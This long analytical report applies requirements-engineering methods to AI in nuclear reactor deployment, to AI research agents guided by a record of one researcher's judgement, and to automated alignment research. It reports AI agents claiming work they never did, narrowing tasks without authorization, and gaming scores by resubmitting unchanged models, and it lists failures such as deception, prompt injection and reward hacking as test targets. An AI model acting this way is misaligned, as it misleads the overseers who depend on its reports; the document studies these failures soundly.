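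A list of obstacles is complete if ruling out every one of them would guarantee the goal, but only relative to what the analyst knows about the world. Van Lamsweerde and Letier also already had the inquiry's findings. Their analysis shows that an analyst can use the method to describe what went wrong and connect it to the goals, but not that an analyst in 1991 would have thought of the same obstacles. Still, someone who negated "the software knows where each ambulance is" would very likely have asked about the radio.

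### Splitting the nuclear challenge

Challenge 5 on the Genesis list is "Delivering Nuclear Energy That is Faster, Safer, Cheaper". Its target is to use AI, "with human-in-the-loop workflows", to at least halve the time it takes to deploy reactors and cut their operating costs by more than 50%, but it gives no figure for safety.

Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, the project for this challenge. The project won $60 million over three years, which World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) describes as the largest single award among the nearly 300 projects. A production version of its platform is due by March 2027, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*.

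The documents give two different reasons for wanting faster and cheaper reactors. The challenge mentions affordable, reliable power for growing demand, "particularly from AI data centers". In a release on its work with the chip company NVIDIA, Idaho National Laboratory (2026) describes a cycle in which AI speeds up reactor development and reactors power more AI. Someone who wants cheaper electricity at home can accept the first reason and reject the second, and might prefer to spend the money on the grid.

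Asking how the goal would be met leads to its subgoals. Argonne National Laboratory, one of the partners, lists targets for several stages and describes AI agents for each. In the table below, the last column, on who else must act, and the entire last row are inferences.

| Subgoal | Argonne's target | Argonne's AI agents | Who else has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and license the reactor | 10 times faster | Share design changes; use past regulatory decisions to help review new designs | Engineers who sign the design; the regulator, who grants the licence |
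| Manufacture the parts | 3 times faster | Track manufacturing | Suppliers and inspectors |
| Build on site | No separate figure | Track construction | Contractors and local authorities |
| Operate the plant | Half the staff | Manage routine tasks; alert people to complex decisions | Operators |
| Keep people safe | No figure | None named | The owner, the regulator and emergency services |

KAOS requires subgoals to add up to the parent goal, and Argonne's two separate targets may not. Suppose a reactor now takes 12 years: four for design and licensing, then two for manufacturing, then six for construction. Meeting both targets cuts the first stage to 0.4 years and the second to about 0.7, for a total of 7.1 years. To reach the six-year target, construction must also get about a year shorter. The split therefore needs either a target for construction or a domain assumption that construction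 takes up a small part of the total time.

The cost target has a similar gap. Even if pay were a plant's only operating cost, halving the staff at the same wages would save only 50%, and the target is higher. The rest of the savings has to come from fuel, maintenance or something else.

### An obstacle and a conflict

The documents contain no obstacle analysis, so this report applies the method to Argonne's subgoals. One subgoal is that a human operator makes every complex decision. The AI agent calls the operator only when it recognises that a decision is complex, so one obstacle is a complex event that the agent classes as routine. Under the domain assumption that a small crew looks only at what the agent flags, no human makes the decision and the goal fails. As in London, the people rely on a record of the world that can be wrong without their knowing.

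One remedy is to send the important sensor readings directly to the control room, so that an alarm doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. This also gives a smaller crew more alarms to deal with, which makes the next problem worse.

Two goals conflict if a boundary condition B can arise under which people cannot achieve both, although they could still achieve either one alone:

D, B, G₁, G₂ ⊢ contradiction

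KAOS's developers call this a divergence, and use "conflict" only for goals that clash in all circumstances. Let G₁ be "halve the control-room crew" and G₂ "a human makes every complex decision". Suppose a site has eight operators on shift and each complex event needs two of them. The full crew can handle four events at once. Halving it leaves four operators, who can handle two. Both goals hold on an ordinary day, but if a storm causes three events at the same time, four operators are not enough. The owner could keep the larger crew and give up G₁, or let the agent deal with the third event and give up G₂.

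A project could run for years without such a storm, and its partners could conclude that the goals are compatible. The partners also describe the agent's authority differently. In Idaho's description, the software would "recommend actions while maintaining human oversight", which would put it in the advisory tier of a delegation policy, whereas Argonne's agents manage routine tasks themselves. The difference may be only in the wording, but somebody has to settle it before deciding how many operators a plant needs.

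### Who wants what

Several stakeholders have published positions on the challenge or on the use of AI in nuclear power:

- Rian Bahran, the Department of Energy's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, wants AI to speed up deployment, make energy more affordable and help the development of AI itself.
- Idaho's director, John Wagner, wants greater urgency and lower costs together with an "uncompromising commitment to safety and technical rigor", as quoted in Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026).
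- NVIDIA, which sells AI hardware, expects AI to make reactors faster, safer and cheaper.
- Microsoft has committed $60 million and is working on automated reactor control and on cutting licensing paperwork (Larson, 2026, *Microsoft's $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*).
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors, has proposed a 553-page overhaul of its own licensing rules, as Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.
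- The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants the government to forbid generative AI in reactor licensing. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even minute errors can compromise safety thresholds.

In the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, the institute's head AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, also objects to running plants without human intervention, calling it dangerous. Some of the institute's evidence on errors dates from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. But its argument doesn't depend only on how often models make mistakes, because even a rare mistake in a safety analysis can be disastrous.

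The supporters' evidence is mostly about speed. In *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, fissionstack gives a second-hand account of a trial in which AI converted a safety analysis into 208 pages of licensing text in a day, instead of the usual four to six weeks. The account doesn't show that the text was correct or that the regulator could review it faster. If only drafting speeds up, applications will wait longer for a reviewer.

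*Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) gives a reason for caution that doesn't depend on any one model. It attributes the safe operation of existing reactors to decades of trial and error, training, shared information and safety culture, and considers the effects of adding AI poorly understood. Some of the staff whom Prometheus would make unnecessary presumably maintain parts of that culture that no procedure mentions.

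### Dependencies and negotiation

A goal tree shows what has to happen but not who depends on whom. Eric Yu developed i* (pronounced "i star") at the University of Toronto in the 1990s to show these dependencies. Each link in an i* dependency model runs from someone who needs something to someone who can provide it. The thing needed may be a goal, which the provider can achieve in any way; a task, which the provider must do in a set way; a resource, such as data; or a softgoal, such as trustworthy advice. Each link gives the party in need an opportunity but also makes it vulnerable, because the provider may not deliver.

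In the nuclear case, a reactor developer depends on Prometheus for draft documents, which are a resource, and on the regulator for a licence, which is a goal. The regulator depends on the developer for an honest safety analysis. Residents near the plant depend on the owner and the regulator for their safety. But Prometheus doesn't need money, data or computing from residents, so they have little influence inside the project even though an accident would harm them most. They have to rely on hearings, courts and elections.

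In Boehm's WinWin method, stakeholders also negotiate a settlement. Each stakeholder states their win conditions, meaning what they need to count the project as a success. Where these conflict, the group records an issue, proposes options and tries to reach an agreement. The negotiation ends when agreements cover every win condition and no issue remains open.

Nobody has published such a negotiation for Prometheus. The table below shows a hypothetical one, based on the documented targets and AI Now's documented position. The operators' win condition and all the options are guesses.

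| | Staffing | Licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Win conditions | Owner: half the operating staff. Operators: enough people in the control room for the worst plausible day | Developers: licensing 10 times faster. AI Now: no generative AI in licensing |
| Options | Halve every team; keep eight operators on shift; keep six and cut more jobs elsewhere | Let AI draft everything; let AI draft but have engineers redo the calculations; use ordinary search and document software |
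| Probable outcome | Six operators on shift, with deeper cuts in planning and paperwork | No agreement |

The staffing issue can be solved because the target is to halve the whole staff, not the control room. The owner can keep six operators, who can handle the storm's three events, and still meet the target by cutting other jobs. WinWin is most useful here because it gets people to state what they need instead of defending their first solution. But this solution shifts the job cuts to employees who plan maintenance and file documents, and they took no part in the negotiation. The parties would have to reopen the agreement to include these employees' own win conditions, such as retraining.

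On licensing, the second option might satisfy a critic who worries only about errors, but it still breaks a ban. Ordinary software would comply with the ban but probably would not make licensing ten times faster. Unless one side changes its mind, the method can only record the issue as unresolved. That is better than an agent quietly choosing one side because its prompt included speed but not safety.

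### People outside the negotiation

Gil says the mission has tried to "bring all the stakeholders to the table", and that its consortium reflects this. The participants include companies, universities and philanthropies. Prometheus lists national laboratories, universities and companies as partners, but no trade union, local government or residents' group. Companies that contribute at least $10 million in cash or in kind get a seat on the board of its industry consortium, and other member companies advise. This is a reasonable way to build a product that companies will use, but a poor way to find out what everyone affected by a reactor would accept.

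Officials also define the goals before any negotiation about how to achieve them. Under the executive order, the Secretary of Energy draws up the list of challenges, the president's science adviser expands it with other agencies, and they review it each year. The order doesn't require them to consult the public. One can answer that voters elected the president and that Congress controls the money. Gil wants Congress to pass a bipartisan law establishing the mission (Axios, 2026, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*), which would give elected representatives more say over its aims.

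Future people cannot take part at all. The order compares the mission with the Manhattan Project, but the comparison leaves out the clean-up that followed. Challenge 7 on the department's own list is to clean up about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive tank waste, part of a clean-up estimated to cost $540 billion over eight decades. Much of the waste comes from making plutonium for weapons, which began with the Manhattan Project. The people who set that goal in the 1940s had urgent reasons, but most of the people who would pay for the clean-up had not been born.

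Negotiators could appoint someone to speak for future people, but that person would be guessing. Future people would presumably want less nuclear waste, but they might also want the low-carbon electricity that reactors produce, so we can't tell which side they would have taken.

### Combining rankings

Even if every stakeholder took part and gave an AI agent an honest ranking of the possible plans, the agent would still need a rule for combining the rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no such rule has all the properties one might reasonably ask for.

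In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns a finite group of at least two people and at least three options. Each person ranks all the options consistently, with ties allowed. A rule must turn every possible combination of such rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. No rule can do this and also meet three conditions:

- **Unanimity:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
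- **Independence:** the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on any third option.
- **No dictator:** there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.

Majority voting shows the difficulty. Imagine three plans for a reactor programme: a fast one, a cheap one and a cautious one.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
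|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Fast | Cheap | Cautious |
| Regulator | Cautious | Fast | Cheap |
| Customer | Cheap | Cautious | Fast |

Two of the three stakeholders prefer the fast plan to the cheap one, two prefer the cheap plan to the cautious one, and two prefer the cautious plan to the fast one. The group's preferences form a cycle, so no plan beats both of the others. If the agent compares the plans in pairs and drops each loser, the winner depends on which pair it compares first, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome.

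Stakeholders need not disagree like this. If they all saw the plans as points on one line from cautious to fast, and each preferred plans closer to their own favourite, majority voting among an odd number of people would give a consistent ranking. The theorem also doesn't rule out negotiation, because negotiators can invent a fourth plan, pay compensation or fail to agree. It applies only to rules based solely on rankings, so a rule that also used how much each person gains or loses could avoid the problem, provided someone could compare one person's losses with another's.

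"Faster, safer, cheaper" raises the same problem if the three criteria take the place of the voters. An agent that has only a ranking of the designs on each criterion can end up in the same circle. Measuring the designs in years, dollars and accident risk gives the agent more information, but someone still has to decide how many dollars, or how many months of delay, a given reduction in risk is worth. The challenge doesn't specify this. If the department's instructions to the agent don't either, the agent will have to choose a figure, and the people who live near the reactor may never learn what it was.

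## Research judgement that a scientist cannot write down

A researcher choosing the next experiment usually can't tell an agent how much each option is worth, the way a government department can put a dollar value on a given reduction in risk and include it in the agent's instructions. The researcher may be sure that one idea deserves a month and another doesn't, yet struggle to explain why to a student. Researchers often call this sense of what is worth pursuing taste. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still counts choosing important questions, not just tractable ones, among the things people do better than machines.

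### A record of one researcher's judgement

*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to study how a simulated four-legged robot finds its way through a forest of obstacles. The robot trains at one obstacle density, and the researchers want to know which training methods still work at up to four times that density. Each trained robot's score, out of 100, is a weighted average of its success rates at six densities, with the most weight on the densest.

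The original automated loop drifted towards small refinements of the best configuration so far. The new loop has two main safeguards. Before each experiment, an agent writes down a prediction and the result that would refute it, and nobody can change either afterwards. The agents also send every decision about direction to kkanbu, a program that answers questions from a record of one researcher's judgement.

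The record has 54 entries. The researcher wrote the first 12 as statements of conviction, and the other 42 came from interviews in which a language model looked for a gap in the record and asked about it. Unlike ordinary clarifying questions, these were about what the researcher values and why. A filter rejected questions about superficial preferences, and each answer led to a deeper question on the same subject. Every entry contains a position, the reason for it and a confidence between 0 and 1. One entry, with confidence 0.90, reads "a score I can't explain mechanistically isn't a real result to me".

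Some questions concerned the researcher's life history. To keep that private, the team invented a biography that could plausibly have led to the same views. The interview answers were drafted in the voice of this invented person, and the researcher approved or edited each one. Zhang and colleagues consider it a strength that the researcher approved statements without having written them. It is also a weakness, because people may accept a plausible statement about themselves that they would never have made. Some participants in Mircea and colleagues' study may similarly have accepted requirements they had never thought of.

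The agents consult kkanbu about what to look for in the literature, which experiment to run, what to examine in the results, and which open question to take up next. kkanbu finds entries that share keywords with the agent's question, along with entries up to two links away from those. A language model then writes an answer in the researcher's voice, with a warning if confidence is low.

### What kkanbu changed

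Zhang and colleagues ran the loop twice on the same eleven lines of research, once with kkanbu and once without. Without it, the same agents decided on direction using only their shared instructions.

| | With kkanbu | Without kkanbu |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that refuted their prediction | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best score from training | 88.48 | 90.96 |
| Experiments that adjusted a robot after training | 5 | 0 |
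| Best score after such an adjustment | 92.43 | – |

Neither run drifted, so the written predictions and the rest of the loop's structure were apparently enough to prevent drift. The best training result came from the run without kkanbu. After two failed experiments, the agents in that run traced the problem to the program that demonstrates routes for the robot to imitate. The program had never moved sideways in about 8.65 million recorded steps, so the robot could not learn to sidestep from it. New demonstrations with braking and sidestepping raised the score from 78.72 to 90.96.

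With kkanbu, the loop searched more widely. One of kkanbu's proposals was a filter that limits the robot's speed when it is on course to hit an obstacle. The filter needs no retraining and raised one robot's score from 87.54 to 92.43. That gain is slightly inflated because the team picked the best of five filter settings using the same densities that determine the score.

Lessons also spread faster with kkanbu. Without it, agents in about seven lines of research separately discovered the teacher's fault before one of them acted on it. With it, a failure in one line influenced the design of another within a day. The team had frozen the record before the run, so it can't have included that failure. Information about the failure presumably reached kkanbu in the material that agents sent with their questions.

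However, kkanbu's attempts at new approaches produced the failures that used the most resources. Its numerical predictions were usually wrong, and its hypotheses held up no more often than the other run's.

The study covers one researcher's judgement and one simulated problem. A different person operated each run, so nobody can separate the operators' skill from kkanbu's effect. The comparison also didn't measure whether kkanbu answered as the researcher would have.

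The clearest effect may not have required a record. One entry lists four places to look for improvements, including adjusting a robot after training. Adding a sentence to the shared instructions might have led the agents in the other run to try this too. Zhang and colleagues planned a similar test, in which they would paste a fixed extract from the record into the agents' prompts, but they never built that version. It therefore remains unclear whether kkanbu adds anything that a page of good instructions would not.

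### Follow-ups that the original authors proposed

A scientist can set the research direction and still leave a lot of judgement to the agent. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. They described each idea in two or three sentences and said what a successful paper would have to show. Claude Opus 5 expanded each proposal into a full specification and a marking scheme, and the scientists made 112 edits to the drafts.

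Some edits revealed judgement that the short description had not conveyed. One project extends a quantum-computer model of waves in plasma. In the draft, the agent would choose a plasma phenomenon and then build a model of it. The scientist reversed the order, so that the agent would choose one way to extend the model and then find out what that extension can describe, because this isn't clear in advance. Correcting a wrong plan was probably easier than writing the right one from scratch, so a language model's draft can be a useful prototype even when it is wrong.

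Nine agents each wrote one paper on each of the 15 ideas, and none of the 135 papers met every condition. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, often because the agent claimed work it had never done. The specifications stated all the conditions, so better elicitation would not have prevented these failures.

In 21 of the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues audited, the agent also changed the task without authorization by running fewer experiments, making an easier comparison or narrowing the aim. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can be reasonable. In one run, the instructions called for ten repeats, but the agent ran one of the comparison methods only once because that method gives the same result every time. Many scientists would do the same. It takes judgement to tell a harmless cut from one that defeats the purpose of the study, and an agent that lacks this judgement should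 propose the cut and wait for an answer.

The scientists then compared some of the finished papers with their own and made 73 criticisms of scientific quality and impact. The marking scheme covered 55 of these, and the automated judge agreed with the scientist on 35. One scientist wrote that the papers "do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings". Another complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how it had motivated the new method, although the judge had rated the paper's use of the literature as substantive. The scientists recognised these faults when they saw them, but had not put them in the marking scheme.

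### When the wording chooses the topic

If the researcher gives less direction, incidental wording in the instructions may decide what the agent studies. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, had agents choose their own questions and revised the instructions over 13 development runs. In one run, when the instructions set computer science as the field and named future AI research agents as the readers, 16 of 19 candidate questions were about the behaviour of AI models or research practice. In a later run, 7 of 15 were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, apparently because the instructions limited the agent's own computing resources.

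The next version removed the field and suggested using open data to discover or help solve societal problems. This time 14 of 15 candidates concerned societal problems, and the agent chose to study how authorities monitor drinking water for PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals. The comparisons were not controlled, because the same revision also added an instruction not to take topics from the agent's resource limits, and other revisions coincided with a change of model.

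Even so, a researcher who adds a casual sentence about who will read the results may be choosing the topic without meaning to. They can check by rewording the instructions several times and having the agent list candidate questions each time. In Fujimura's later runs, choosing a topic took between 33 and 72 minutes, so the check takes little time compared with a whole study. If the topics change with the wording, the researcher needs to say more about what they want.

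### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could put into words but haven't, sometimes because they don't realise it matters. In the 1970s Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded using published descriptions alone. One reason was that certain wires had to be short. Builders who copied a working laser could get this right without knowing it was important.

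Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. A physicist can write equations for balancing, but a rider can't use them. The chemist who can tell at a glance that a slurry has gone wrong probably has this kind of knowledge.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which depends on what local drivers expect. In research, this knowledge includes which results researchers in a field would find surprising, which comparisons reviewers will accept and which shortcuts are harmless.

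Laddering is one of several methods that psychologists and software analysts use to draw out expert knowledge. An interviewer repeatedly asks "why?" to get from a concrete preference to the value behind it, or "how would you tell?" to get from a value to visible signs of it. The kkanbu interviews are a form of laddering. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) proposes a similar dialogue for researchers who have only a vague intuition, and the dialogue continues until it is clear what bothers them about their field.

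In a repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s, the expert says which two of three cases are alike and how the third differs. In a think-aloud session, the expert says whatever comes to mind while working. In an apprenticeship, a learner works on real tasks beside the expert, who corrects the learner.

| Method | Relational | Somatic | Collective |
|---|---|---|---|
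| Laddering | Reasons that the expert has never been asked for | Very little | The expert's own account of the field's standards |
| Repertory grid | Distinctions that the expert makes but has never named | Evidence that the expert can tell cases apart, but little about how | One member's standards, or a group's if several people fill in grids |
| Thinking aloud | What the expert checks, and in what order | Little, because practised skills are too fast to describe | Little |
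| Apprenticeship | Details that nobody thought to mention | The skill itself, if the learner has a suitable body | The most, over months or years |

Interviews suited the robot project because simulations require almost no physical skill. An agent with a similar record for the chemist would miss whatever the chemist sees in the slurry, unless it also had a camera and many labelled examples.

Collins doubted that machines could acquire collective tacit knowledge, because they don't take part in social life. Language models have at least read much of what a community writes. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares their research proposals with what human communities later published, and finds that the models propose many of the same directions as a community but seldom the same concrete approaches. A person who had read all the papers but never worked in a laboratory might do much the same.

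### A repertory grid for three experiments

Suppose a researcher on the robot project is considering three experiments, all of which the agents actually ran:

- **Reward:** double the reward for progress towards the goal, then retrain the robot.
- **Teacher:** record new demonstrations with braking and sidestepping, then retrain.
- **Filter:** limit a trained robot's speed when its course would hit an obstacle.

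The interviewer asks which two of the three experiments are alike. The researcher, whose answers here are invented, says that Teacher and Filter deal with a known cause of crashes, while Reward just changes a number to see what happens. The interviewer turns this difference into a scale from 1 to 5, and the researcher rates all three on it.

When asked for another pairing, the researcher says that Reward and Teacher both need slow retraining. The third time, they say that Reward and Filter leave the demonstrations alone, while Teacher tests an assumption the whole project had made. Finally, they rate how much they want to run each experiment.

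| 1 means | 5 means | Reward | Teacher | Filter | Distance from preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a number to see what happens | Deals with a known cause of crashes | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Slow to test | Quick to test | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Accepts what the project takes for granted | Questions it | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Least want to run | Most want to run | 1 | 5 | 3 | – |

The last column adds up the differences between each row and the bottom one. For speed, the differences are 1, 4 and 2, which total 7. The researcher's preferences match the first and third scales closely but have little to do with speed, even though someone might well mention speed first if asked directly what matters.

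Three experiments are too few to separate the first scale from the third. The interviewer should find an experiment that scores differently on the two scales, such as one that deals with a known cause of crashes but questions nothing, and ask how much the researcher wants to run it. A useful grid would probably need about ten experiments.

The interviewer can then use laddering to elicit reasons. Asked why it matters to question what the project takes for granted, the researcher might say that every robot trained on the same demonstrations inherits their faults. Asked why that matters, they might say they want findings that hold for more than one training method. An agent can apply that reason to experiments that were not in the grid.

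### Learning from choices

Researchers can also choose between proposals without explaining why. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, collected 15 such choices from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms and predicted ten more. Their method starts with a general model of which proposals are preferable and adjusts it to the individual. It scored 0.693 on a measure that gives more weight to choices the researcher felt sure about. A score of 1 means that every prediction was right regardless of which proposal came first. When a language model instead summarised the 15 choices as a written profile and predicted from that, it scored 0.481.

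This seems to be only weak evidence that words lose much of a person's judgement, because the general model scored 0.680 before it had learned anything about the individual. Adjusting it to the individual improved its result by about one choice in a test of only 70.

In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 research ideas. Given two ideas, models trained on one researcher's ratings picked the one that researcher preferred in 77% to 80% of cases, and the one the other researcher preferred in about 75%. Models trained on language models' ratings picked the idea the researchers preferred in only 46% to 67% of cases. The two researchers seem to share much of their judgement, though two people are a small sample.

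Researchers can still differ sharply, and two researchers in Fan and colleagues' study made opposite choices between the same proposals. An agent could therefore start with a model of the field's preferences and focus its questions on cases where the researcher is likely to disagree with that model.

### Judgement on new ground

A record of past judgement may be a poor guide to something new. In the robot study, each run reserved two lines of research for entirely new approaches. With kkanbu, every completed experiment in those lines refuted its prediction, whereas without it at least one did not. This is weak evidence because most new approaches fail, but it suggests that the record did not help much with them.

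Recording reasons as well as positions should make it easier to extend the record to new cases. Fan and colleagues tested a similar extension by applying judgement learned from quantum proposals to other fields. Simulated users engaged more with the proposals that the learned method ranked higher than a simple prompt did. This was true in 67% of decided comparisons within quantum research and 58% in other fields. Real people, however, may change their standards when they change fields.

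Confidence values help only partly. They presumably reflect how firmly the researcher holds a view, so a question about something new may match a firm view that no longer applies. In the nine cases where kkanbu flagged low confidence, it declined to answer four times and gave advice with a warning five times. It would be safer to stop and ask the researcher, then add their answer and reason to the record. Nine questions over 45 experiments would be a small burden.

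### One person's blind spots

Zhang and colleagues accept that their system's output can't go beyond what kkanbu considers good. If the researcher has never taken an approach seriously, the agents probably won't either, and they can work through the remaining options much faster than the researcher could.

Strong individual preferences are also useful to science. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) points out that researchers' differing tastes let a community pursue several directions at once. Its example is Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on deep learning for years before most of the field recognised it. An agent that followed the field's average preference would probably have given up on deep learning.

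An agent without the record still has blind spots, because it then relies on the model's own habits. Fujimura evaluated the final system with five runs, none of which had access to another. All five still listed the same satellite dataset as a promising technology, and four of the five chosen studies used data of that kind. This is partly because the instructions required recent technology with public data. In the robot study, the agents without kkanbu never tried adjusting a robot after training. A popular model's blind spots could reach further than one researcher's, affecting everyone who uses the model rather than one laboratory.

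Comparing the two robot runs also showed that the project had mistaken a limitation of one component for a weakness of the whole approach. Some robots in the study plan a series of points to pass through, and a separate controller steers them from one to the next. When the agents without kkanbu trained such a robot on the sidestepping demonstrations, its score fell to 8.06. The agents with kkanbu raised the score of the same kind of robot from 63.39 to 78.48, partly by adding a component that could nudge it sideways. Together, these results showed that the controller had been preventing sideways movement. A laboratory could set up such comparisons deliberately by giving some of its runs a second researcher's record, or none.

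## AI agents doing alignment research

A researcher who cannot explain their judgement may still be able to write a test for the result they want. An agent can then try hundreds of methods and keep the one that scores best, without knowing why the researcher cares about the result. In August 2026 Anthropic published two studies that are relevant to how well this approach works for alignment research. In one, agents trained language models to do better on existing safety tests. In the other, models judged research proposals, for which no such test exists.

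### Ten failures that already had tests

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten alignment failures in small language models. They chose failures that were already widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly show. Each failure had three to five visible tests, which the agents tried to improve on, and one hidden test.

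| Failure | What the model does wrong | Visible tests | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with a user | Factual questions, feedback on users' work, and disputes where users ask if they behaved badly | Questions with a false premise |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | Requests hidden by odd strings of text, role-play or rewording | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
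| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Hidden instructions in text; attempts to hijack the model | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Choices in text-adventure games and other tasks | Unseen games |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | Statements under pressure, compared with the model's own beliefs | New incentives to deceive |
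| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Answers and claims, compared with documents | Consistency of summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Reference letters and professional biographies | Scenes with two people |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Cases about who may learn what | Cases under European data protection law |
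| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | Prompts that reveal how the answer will be scored; chances to alter the scoring | Games that set reward against ethics |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Stated confidence; unanswerable questions | Science questions |

For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

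share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

On one hallucination test the untrained model scored 0.577, so a method that raised this to about 0.79 would close half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each test, found by multiplying the shares together and taking the root. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, however well it does on the others.

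The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, received a briefing that was much more explicit than most research requests. It defined the failure as a specific behaviour, listed the visible tests with the model's current score on each, and gave a hint for improving each score. For hallucination, the model had to assert only what its source supported and stick to a correct verdict under pressure, while staying useful. The briefing also told the agents that refusing or hedging could not raise the score and that a hidden test would follow. They could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model, and each training run had about 30 minutes on one processor.

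Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Before each run, an agent had to write a short paper on its method, which it could not change afterwards. Another model checked the code for rule-breaking. A later review of all 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

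### Agents and experienced researchers

For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved results on the hidden test. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the visible tests. Their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly reduced bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that uses one language model to provoke another with difficult conversations.

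Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw how their ideas scored, whereas the agents could revise theirs about 150 times, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Anthropic's most striking figures, for deception, compare the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap, with the average of six human proposals, which closed 20%. The best human proposal came much closer, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over it at 20%. That proposal used the same main idea as the agents' winning method, training the model to answer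 under pressure as it would without pressure.

Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that began with a researcher's proposal and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found no clear difference in how well the two groups did. A starting idea apparently adds little once somebody has chosen the tests, at least when the agents can try so many ideas. The agents still depended on human ideas, because every search began with a survey of published research. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had earlier found, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed people on another alignment problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it.

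Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to open-ended work that people find hard to supervise, and they do not conclude that agents can take over alignment research as a whole. They also say that stronger researchers with more time might have done better. They did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of its safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues caution that this result covers only the ten failures they measured, not alignment overall.

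### A fit criterion for sycophancy

In Suzanne and James Robertson's Volere method, a way of writing requirements that dates from the 1990s, every requirement needs a fit criterion, a measurement that shows whether a solution satisfies it. For example, "the catalyst should last" might become "the catalyst keeps 90% of its activity after 1,000 hours in the plant's own feed". If nobody can find a fit criterion, the requirement is probably either vague or several requirements combined.

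Applied to "reduce sycophancy", the method goes roughly like this:

1. Write down why anyone wants it. People act on a model's answers, and a false answer that pleases them can do harm.
2. Find something to measure, such as how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees.
3. Set a limit. Out of 500 correct answers, the model may abandon no more than 25 when the user insists on a wrong one.
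4. Ask the people concerned whether they would accept any model that met the limit. They would not, because a model that never changes its mind would pass.
5. Add what was missing. When a user points out a real mistake, the model must correct it at least 95% of the time.

The fourth step, validation, is easy to skip because the work already looks finished after the third. Chen and colleagues' measure doesn't complete the third step, because it has a scale for sycophancy but sets no limit on how much is acceptable. Researchers can use it to rank two methods, but not to show that a model is no longer too sycophantic to use.

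Combining the tests also hides which ones improved. The agents' best sycophancy method closed 26.4% of the gap overall, including 67.7% on feedback and 33.3% on personal disputes. Because the overall figure is a geometric mean, the method must have closed only about 8% of the gap on the remaining test, factual questions. Yet factual questions most directly test sycophancy as the study defines it, which is giving up the truth to agree with a user.

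### What drops out between "safe" and a score

"Make AI systems safe" has no single fit criterion, so somebody has to split it into parts. Each step towards the agents' score makes the goal easier to measure and leaves something out:

| Wider goal | Narrower goal | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems are safe | Each model behaves well | Harm that arises when well-behaved systems, people and institutions interact |
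| A model behaves well | It avoids ten failures | Other failures, such as political bias, and any that nobody has noticed yet |
| It avoids a failure | It avoids one form of it | For deception, lying because someone told it to |
| It avoids that form | It passes three to five tests | Failures that are rare or appear only over days of work |
| It passes the tests | It gets a high combined score | Which of the tests improved |
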